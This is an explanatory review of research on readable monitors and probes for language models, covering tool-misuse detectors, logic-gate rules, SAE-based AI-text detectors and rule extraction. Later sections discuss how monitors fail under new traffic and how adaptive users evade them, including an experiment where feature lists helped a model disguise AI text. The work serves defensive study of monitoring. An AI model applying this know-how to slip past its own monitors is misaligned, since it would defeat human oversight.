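Language models increasingly use tools such as search engines and databases, and they can misuse these tools. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors for three kinds of misuse. In over-calling, the model uses a tool when none is suitable. In a missing call, it fails to use a tool it needs. In an invalid call, it chooses a suitable tool but gives it the wrong values.

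They started with the 3% of neurons that had the largest effect on the model's activations in failed cases and the 3% that had the largest effect in correct ones. A logistic regression with a penalty on its weights then reduced these thousands of neurons to a much smaller set. The detectors for over-calling and missing calls work at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The detector for invalid calls works after the model has written the call but before the tool runs.

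The team tested six models. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Failure | AUC across six models | Neurons used |
|---|---|---|
| Over-calling | 0.908 to 0.996 | 21 to 107 |
| Missing call | 0.895 to 1.000 | 10 to 110 |
| Invalid call | 0.856 to 0.895 | 255 to 742 |

Ke and colleagues also report that one or two neurons can be enough to detect missing calls, but this is not the size of the working detectors.

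The near-perfect scores for over-calling and missing calls partly reflect the choice of test cases. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only prompts where all eight failed or all eight succeeded. For over-calling on Qwen3-4B, this excluded 22 of 177 test prompts, which were probably the hardest to predict.

The best point at which to detect failures changes when a model reasons before it answers. For over-calling on Qwen3-4B, average precision was 0.08 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. Average precision is high when a detector ranks real failures first. A monitor that worked well without reasoning could therefore miss most failures once a company turned reasoning on.

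The team also intervened when a detector predicted a failure, adjusting the model's activations to encourage or discourage a tool call. Averaged over the six models, over-calling fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on prompts that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

These detectors are small but hardly readable. The neurons have no descriptions, and random sets of neurons with the same size and distribution across layers detected failures almost as well. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, changing only the random seed of the fitting software replaced 88 of the 100 most important neurons for over-calling. A reader can therefore learn little from a list of the chosen neurons about why the model misuses tools.

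### What readability costs in accuracy

The GateWatch experiments give the clearest estimates of how much performance a developer loses by replacing a dense probe with a very short rule. GateWatch's five-gate rules scored 9.8 percentage points lower than the best dense probe when both used only the last token at layer 20. The gap was 3.4 points when GateWatch could use all layers and tokens and the dense probe could not, so the first comparison is fairer.

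Most of the loss comes from using so few features rather than from using logic. Spanioli and David also converted logistic regressions on up to 256 on/off features from layer 20 into logic gates without pruning them. These circuits averaged 79.17%, 2.5 points below the full SAE probe, but they averaged 6,157 gates, far too many to read. Five-gate rules on the same layer scored five points below the unpruned circuits.

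Other classifiers, including a logistic regression, scored between 80.39% and 80.61% when given the exact bits that the five-gate Search rules had selected, while the rules themselves scored 80.49%. A developer could therefore get about the same accuracy on these tasks from a short weighted score as from logic gates, and could choose whichever form readers find easier.

Using few bits loses accuracy because texts with opposite labels can have the same bit pattern. In the task of detecting sadness in tweets, 95% of examples had the same eight-bit pattern as at least one example with the opposite label. With 128 bits, 0.2% of examples did, but only about 7% of test examples had a pattern that had appeared in training.

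How five-gate rules compare with the full SAE probe also depends heavily on the task. On 13 tasks where the answer depends mainly on which concepts appear in a text, such as detecting spam, the rules beat the probe by 2.57 points on average. On 11 tasks that require relating parts of a text to each other, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, they trailed by 5.58 points. Some of the most important monitoring tasks are probably of this second kind, such as checking whether an AI agent's action matches what the user asked for.

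Some other comparisons, in which readability appears not to reduce accuracy, test something narrower. In the tool-misuse experiments on Qwen3-4B, the neuron detectors were slightly better than dense probes. For predicting whether a task needed a tool, a detector with 151 neurons had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a probe with 94,720 inputs. This is evidence that a detector can work with few inputs, but those inputs were not readable. Griffin and colleagues found that giving every question one point was as accurate, within noise, as learning a weight for each. That supports simple scoring when successes are rare, but both models used the same readable questions.

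Zhang and colleagues suggest using existing features for the harms those features already capture well and training dense probes for the rest. Readable rules work well on requests for copyrighted text. In a test with 74 requests for the text of books or songs, every copyright rule caught at least 92% of the requests it was meant for and flagged no more than 2% of the rest. LMSM can run readable rules and dense probes in the same policy, so a company can use readable rules where they work and keep the accuracy of probes elsewhere.

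## Whether readable monitors can be relied on

A company that replaces a dense probe with a short rule usually gives up some accuracy. In return, people can check the rule. The full argument for readable monitors has four premises:

1. The rule is short enough for a person to read in full.
2. The labels on its features are accurate.
3. Someone who reads the rule can tell whether it is wrong.
4. The rule keeps working after deployment.

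Shortness is the easiest of these to achieve. The five-gate GateWatch rules used only 3.8 features on average. There is less evidence that labels are accurate, that readers notice mistakes, and that rules keep working.

### Whether the labels are accurate

Another language model usually writes the labels for SAE features, and it can get them wrong. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to solve this by discarding features with poor labels. Their detectors decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text:

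1. They ran each text through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and used SAEs at four layers to extract features.
2. For each feature, a second language model read excerpts from ten texts and wrote a label of up to 20 words.
3. Using only that label, the second model predicted how strongly the feature would activate on 50 texts. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual activations, so a perfect label scores 1.
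4. They dropped every feature that scored below 0.7 and trained a logistic regression on the rest.

The next table shows the share of AI-written texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones. All the detectors were trained on the COLING dataset. The last two columns cover texts that differ from the training data.

| Detector | Features | Familiar texts | New COLING texts | RAID texts |
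|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque: Gemma trained as a detector | – | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Counts of grammar and style | all | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary Gemma, ordinary SAEs | all | 84.0% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| | score above 0.7 | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary Gemma, SAEs adapted to COLING | all | 86.8% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| | score above 0.7 | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemma trained as a detector, adapted SAEs | all | 98.1% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
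| | score above 0.7 | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |

Dropping poorly labelled features hurt detection less when the SAEs had been adapted. With ordinary SAEs, the share of new COLING texts that the detector caught fell by 20 points. With adapted SAEs, the loss was at most 5.4 points, and the detectors sometimes improved slightly. A developer who can adapt the SAEs can therefore use only well-labelled features without losing much accuracy.

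A label can pass this test and still be too broad. Suppose a feature activates on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. Similarly, every fast account in the account data is unverified, so the label "fast account" would fit a feature that responds only to accounts that are both fast and unverified. Raising the cutoff would not help, because the test has no cases that could expose the error.

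Dugan and colleagues informally checked how common this is by having language models turn a sample of labels into exact text patterns. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

They also tested whether each feature affected the detector's verdict as expected. A language model rewrote texts to remove one labelled feature at a time, and they compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated importance. For academic peer reviews, with poorly labelled features excluded, the rank correlation was about 0.8, and at least 89% of features moved the score in the expected direction. For the more varied COLING texts, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.62. With ordinary SAEs, only 60% of features moved the score in the expected direction, not much better than chance. The rewriting probably explains some of this, because it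 also changed features it was supposed to leave alone.

Names for whole rules can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues named each of their rules for Gemma-3-4B after a category of harm. The "illegal activity" rule fired on 33% of prompts in its own category but on 37% of chemical and biological ones. Seven of the eight category rules they tested on two models fired most often on their own category, so the names are useful but not exact.

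### Whether readers can spot a wrong rule

The peer-review detectors are the best example of readers finding a suspicious rule. All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on this task, which led Dugan and colleagues to suspect that the data contained a shortcut. They looked at the most influential features and found that many concerned formatting. One feature, which responds to double colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but in only 11 by people. Another, which responds to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop, was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones.

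A reader can see at once that these features are unrelated to the quality of a review, but deciding whether the detector should use them is harder. Dugan and colleagues point out that a formatting habit may be legitimate evidence if it appears in AI-written text across many settings. But formatting is easy to change, and a person who happens to use the same template could be falsely accused. The readable detector lets its operator decide whether to use each feature, a choice that an operator of the opaque detector would not know existed.

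Spanioli and David also claim that their GateWatch rules reveal shortcuts in datasets, but they do not identify a specific one. Some of their results do suggest shortcuts. For example, a rule with at most five gates separated real from fake news with 100% accuracy on 2,095 test articles. Judging whether news is true should require knowledge of the events, so the rule probably relies on a difference in how the two sets of articles were written or collected.

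Other GateWatch rules show why reading a rule may not be enough to understand it. One classifies sentences as grammatically acceptable or not with 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for the full SAE probe. The labels on two of its features mention financial performance and legal evidence, which have no obvious connection to grammar. The rule may depend on a shortcut, or the labels may be wrong, and a reader cannot tell which without looking at the texts that activate the features.

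None of these studies measured how often ordinary reviewers notice a bad rule. Spanioli and David say they have not tested whether practitioners understand their rules better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. Dugan and colleagues themselves found the formatting shortcuts, and near-perfect scores had already made them suspect a problem. A company should therefore test its own reviewers, for example by planting faulty rules among good ones and counting how many they catch.

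### Recovering a rule from an opaque classifier

A company that already has an accurate but opaque monitor might try to extract a readable rule from it instead of replacing it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, do this for language models trained to classify text, such as spam or toxic comments. Their method works as follows:

1. It translates the classifier's intermediate activations into words from the model's vocabulary and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
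2. It treats each word as a yes/no variable, which is on if the word appears among these results anywhere in the text.
3. It ranks the words by how much more often they are on when the classifier gives one answer than when it gives the other, and keeps the top few.
4. It fits a short logical rule or a weighted score to the classifier's answers.

For the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all on. "Amazing" pushes the rule towards a positive label, but the other two outweigh it, so the rule labels the text negative, as the classifier does. Neither "amazing" nor "worse" appears in the text. On average, only 9.8% of a variable's activations come from texts that contain the word it is named after, so a reader who takes the names literally will misunderstand the rule.

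The recovered rule approximates the classifier. Across six yes/no tasks, its fidelity averaged 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with a weighted score on 16, where it ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam text messages. Scores based on 16 words from the text averaged only 71.7%, so the internal variables contain much more information about the classifier's decisions than the words do.

Auditors are usually most interested in the classifier's mistakes, which the rules reproduce less well. On 281 test cases where the classifier was wrong, the rule gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues fitted the rule to the correct labels instead, using the same variables, it still matched 63.7% of the mistakes. Fitting the rule to the classifier's answers therefore added very little information about where the classifier goes wrong.

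In another experiment, fidelity rose while the explanations got worse. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. Training this model to match the classifier's verdicts as well raised fidelity from an average of 91.1% to 93.3%, but lowered the F1 score for predicting the variables from 0.686 to 0.655. All 16 variables were correct for only 17% of texts. A company that looked only at fidelity would choose the second version, even though its explanations describe the original classifier less accurately.

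Recovered rules are still useful for finding things to investigate. Deleting the words a rule picked out moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did. This is reasonable evidence that the rules find text that affects the classifier's score, but it doesn't show that they fully explain its decisions.

### Performance after deployment

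A rule with accurate labels can still fail when the traffic changes. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested this with SAE features from GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety found features that respond to particular names in this role and used ten of them as monitors to predict which name the model was about to give.

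Each monitor had an AUC of 1.00 and kept it when Munigety replaced the places and objects or reworded the sentence. But the false-positive rate, averaged over five of the features, rose from 1% on the original kind of prompt to 3% with new places and objects and 4% with new wording. At the 4% rate, a million harmless requests would produce 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks positive cases above negative ones, so it can stay high even when scores rise and more negative cases exceed a fixed threshold.

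Raising the threshold nearly eliminated false alarms on a mixture of original and changed prompts, and the monitors still caught 99% of the cases they were meant to catch. This kind of problem is therefore easy to fix, but only if the operator has labelled examples of the new traffic.

New names were a bigger problem. Munigety tried eight names that were not in the original prompts, and for each one the most active feature was one of three that were not among the ten. This is not very surprising, since Munigety chose each of the ten for a particular name. But it shows how a monitor can have correct labels for every feature it lists and still lack others it needs, a gap that nobody would notice by reading it.

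The experiment used only one model and one sentence template. The monitors detected which name the model would give, not whether that name was wrong. Munigety's estimate that monitoring would save a company 99.1% of the cost of errors relies on assumed costs and equates detecting the name with detecting an error.

How well the AI-text detectors handled new texts depended more on the model they were built on than on whether they were readable. The opaque detector caught 98.9% of familiar AI-written texts but only 53.2% of the new COLING ones. The readable detector built from it fell slightly further, from 96.7% to 49.1%. The detectors built on ordinary Gemma did better on new texts, including the version with no filtering for good labels. Training Gemma as a detector seems to have made it overfit the training data, and building a readable detector from its features did not fix that.

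Some dense probes have also done well on new material. Spanioli and David note that Google and Anthropic have explored using probes to detect misuse in their public systems. The best detailed figures come from the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained for Qwen3-4B. On 224 harmful prompts about behaviours not used in development, the probes reduced attack success from 36.2% to 2.2%. They intervened in 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on their readable rules, so it is unclear which kind of monitor works better on new material.

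A language model monitor can give different verdicts on the same request, because the exact numbers a model computes depend slightly on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues submitted prompts twice, their probes reached different decisions on 0.8% to 6.3% of the pairs. One mismatch is therefore much weaker evidence that a company has changed its monitor if the monitor is a language model than if it is a published rule list. For a language model monitor, an auditor would need many mismatches, or a repeat test under controlled conditions, to show a change.

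### Users who adapt to the monitor

Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues has shown that inputs crafted against a particular monitor can evade it. LMSM, their system for applying monitors to the right requests, relies on each detector to resist such inputs. The team tested its detectors on standard collections of harmful prompts, whose writers had never seen those detectors. Spanioli and David also used fixed datasets. These results provide little evidence of how well the monitors would work against users who learn from each refusal.

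Repeated attempts alone can make a benchmark figure misleading. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, which is the overall attack success rate with Zhang and colleagues' probes, a user who made 20 attempts would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, and only a test with repeated attempts can measure it.

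A convincing adaptive test would have to report:

- what the attackers knew, including whether they had the rule, its thresholds or only the verdicts
- how many attempts and how much time they had for each goal, with a goal counted as lost if any attempt succeeded
- whether the responses that got through were still harmful, since evading a monitor with a useless request achieves nothing
- how many ordinary requests the monitor refused at the same settings
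- how a dense probe performed against attackers with equivalent access
- what happened when the defenders repaired the monitor and the attackers tried again.

The last two matter most for deciding whether readability is worth having. A test needs a dense probe for comparison to separate the effect of readability from the general weakness of monitors, and it needs a second round to include repair, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a readable rule.

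### Whether readability helps the defender more

Dugan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much readable features help an adversary. They used a language model to disguise AI-written texts from detectors. With simple instructions, it changed the detectors' verdicts on at most 8.7% of texts. With the detector's list of active features for each text, updated over three rounds, it changed the verdicts on 60% to 100%. The extra rounds explain part of the difference, but the feature list also helped more than general advice in a single round.

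Dugan and colleagues present this as evidence that their feature lists are fairly complete, because changing the listed features usually changed the verdict. That is a reasonable reading, but it means that a more faithful explanation is also more useful to someone who wants a different verdict. But they did not give an attacker repeated access to the opaque detector's scores, which might have been nearly as useful as the explanations. The experiment therefore shows that detailed explanations help an adversary, but not that a readable detector is easier to defeat than an opaque one.

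Zhang and colleagues show how readable rules can make a defender's repairs easier. LMSM records the rule behind each refusal, so an operator can trace false refusals to the rule that causes them. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the rule for requests to reproduce books raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by seven percentage points. An operator who does not need that rule can switch it off and leave the others running.

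Much of this benefit comes from having separate detectors for separate harms. LMSM also records which dense probe caused a refusal, and an operator can switch that probe off in the same way. Readability helps when the operator wants to fix a detector rather than switch it off. An operator who sees that a rule depends on bold headings can remove that feature and collect better examples, but would have to guess what a faulty dense probe had learned. None of these studies timed such repairs or compared them with retraining a probe, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

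A company can usually let its engineers and outside auditors read a monitor without showing it to users, whereas a lender has to tell rejected applicants its reasons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules could help adversaries but argue that they also let practitioners find faults before deployment. If users can't see the monitor, readability probably helps the defender more than the adversary. But outsiders can still learn a lot about short rules from the monitor's decisions, so the company should also test it against people who know the rules.

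A monitor can also work alongside other defences. On HarmBench, a filter that reads finished responses let through harmful content for 3.3% of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' probes did so for 1.7%, as scored by the same judge. Together they let it through for 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether combining detectors makes adaptive attacks harder to carry out.

The balance is less favourable when the people being monitored have a right to an explanation. A student or reviewer accused of submitting AI-written text needs to know which features led to the accusation, and an honest one may need this to show that the detector was wrong. An institution could explain each disputed decision once, to the person concerned, rather than explain any text on request. That would give the accused something to contest and make it harder for others to use the explanations in repeated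 attempts to evade the detector.
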